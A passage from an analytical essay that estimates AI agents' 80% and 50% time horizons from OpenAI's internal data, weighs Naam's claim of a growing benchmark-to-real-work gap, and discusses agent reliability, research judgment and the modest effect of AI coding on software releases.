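ln(0.46/0.54) ≈ −0.16 and ln(0.35/0.65) ≈ −0.62.

The log-odds of success therefore fall by 0.46 each time the task doubles in length. An 80% success rate has log-odds of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so reaching the 80% horizon takes (1.39 + 0.16) / 0.46 ≈ 3.4 halvings from 2.8 hours, which gives about 16 minutes.

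Naam had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for requests that were ambiguous or impossible, and for faults in the tools that agents used. This adjustment makes the gap smaller, which works against his conclusion. He writes that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much, but the 80% horizon is very sensitive to it. If 10% of the requests were ones that no agent could have completed, the calculation above gives 26 minutes for the rest. If the share was 20%, it gives 44 minutes, and the gap shrinks from 33 times to about 12.

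OpenAI hasn't shown that so many requests were impossible, but the share may not be tiny. The company judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro to be broken, even though people had prepared them for a test. A researcher typing a quick request to an agent has less reason to make sure it is complete.

The human times may not be comparable either, because METR's times are for people new to a project. If OpenAI's classifier estimated times for the company's own experienced staff, that could explain up to a tenfold difference and leave a gap of about threefold. Naam considers this and points out that the gaps are larger than tenfold. But a tenfold difference combined with a fairly high share of impossible requests could explain nearly all of the gap at OpenAI.

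Naam's second claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict. The same calculation for March and October gives a similar result at 80%, but a very different one at 50%:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |
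| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | About 5 months |

These are rough estimates from two bands of tasks. The 80% row is less reliable because none of the success rates behind it is close to 80%. At 50%, progress was only somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. Agents improved a lot at longer tasks but may have kept failing at a similar share of short ones, as we would expect if some requests are bad whatever their length. Google's published figures cover only one period, so they can't show a trend.

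Few people have replied to Naam in detail. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited the exponential trends as evidence that very powerful AI is close, but he doesn't test Naam's argument.

Well before Naam wrote, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) predicted that horizons on all economically valuable tasks would differ by several orders of magnitude, because the real world is more varied than benchmarks. METR found no clear case of progress slower than exponential in the areas it examined, though the pace varied. Tesla's self-driving software was improving at about 0.6 doublings a year, far more slowly than models were improving at programming.

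A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At four months per doubling, performance on real work would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months, but at the 19 months per doubling estimated above, it would take about eight years. The rate of progress on real work therefore matters more than the current size of the gap, and OpenAI's data aren't yet enough to determine that rate.

Naam is right that benchmark horizons don't show how long an agent can reliably work alone inside an AI company. His figures are weaker evidence that AI is improving slowly.

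### Why real work is harder

Part of the difficulty is that people leave information out of their requests. METR writes its tasks to be complete and clear, so that they are fair to both people and models, but most real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code and unwritten knowledge. An employee asked to "fix the report like last time" knows which report it is and what was wrong with it, while a model has to be told or find out.

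AA-Briefcase gives models this kind of background in thousands of files, and the best models still missed details scattered across them. More information alone may not be enough, because the model also has to pick out the parts that matter.

Judgment is another weakness. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both.

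The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When AI reviewers found many of the same problems that the human reviewers later raised, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something new. Both agents stopped with time left and more than half of their model-usage budget unspent.

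Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The rejections are therefore weaker evidence than the logs, which show that the agents had the time and money to try again but didn't.

OpenAI's staff report similar weaknesses. According to TechRadar, agents still struggle to plan experiments, and work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Newsroom America reports that models also did poorly on METR's judgment tasks. But this weakness may be shrinking. OpenAI's staff credited people with the main ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, the company's programming agent, helped with important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra.

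Even an agent that understands the goal has to avoid mistakes over many steps. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from an error, it completes a 20-step task

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of the time. To complete the task 80% of the time, it would need to get each step right 98.9% of the time. A fairly small improvement on each step can therefore more than double the success rate on the whole task.

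Real agents often notice and fix their mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic for some tasks. It is most accurate when an early mistake, such as using an outdated spreadsheet, is hard to notice. Many jobs also need more than 80% reliability, and Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* argues that real tasks often require 95% or more.

ShellBench, which appeared in November 2026, tests reliability by running each task three times under identical conditions. The tasks are everyday jobs involving emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of which are out of date or fraudulent. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra did best, but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. A model with the same 79% chance of success on every task would also succeed in all three runs only about half the time.

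Some failures would be serious outside a test. In one task, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. These are the two worst examples reported, so they overstate how often agents fail in general. The benchmark did not test the software that companies build for their own consumer products, which may work better.

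### More code, but not as much more software

Success on individual tasks is still not the same as producing more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

By the highest figure, activity grew to 2.8 times its earlier level while releases grew to 1.3 times theirs, so releases per unit of activity fell by more than half. Programmers may have needed more code for each release, or written code that was never released.

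Work that AI didn't speed up could also explain the difference. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a piece of software, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The total time falls to

0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, which allows about 30% more releases. Deciding what to build, testing it and getting others to approve it would take as long as before. The 36% is only an illustration chosen to match the result, but it shows that a large gain in coding and a small gain in releases are compatible.

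The downloads suggest that demand for new software is a further limit. A program that was not worth writing before AI made coding cheaper may not attract many users. But downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since a company can benefit from a program that only its staff use.

OpenAI's records show a similar difference between activity and results. Its agents' running time rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Its researchers are also running more experiments than before, but OpenAI points out that its computing power has grown too. Agents can run longer because people use them better or because the agents repeat work and take wrong turns, so running time doesn't measure how much faster research is moving.

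People also have to check what agents produce. The day after OpenAI released its large collection of AI-written mathematics in October 2026, it withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians have unusually good tools for finding such mistakes, including programs that can check every step of a formal proof. Most workplaces have nothing comparable, so the time needed to check AI's work may limit how much of it people can use.
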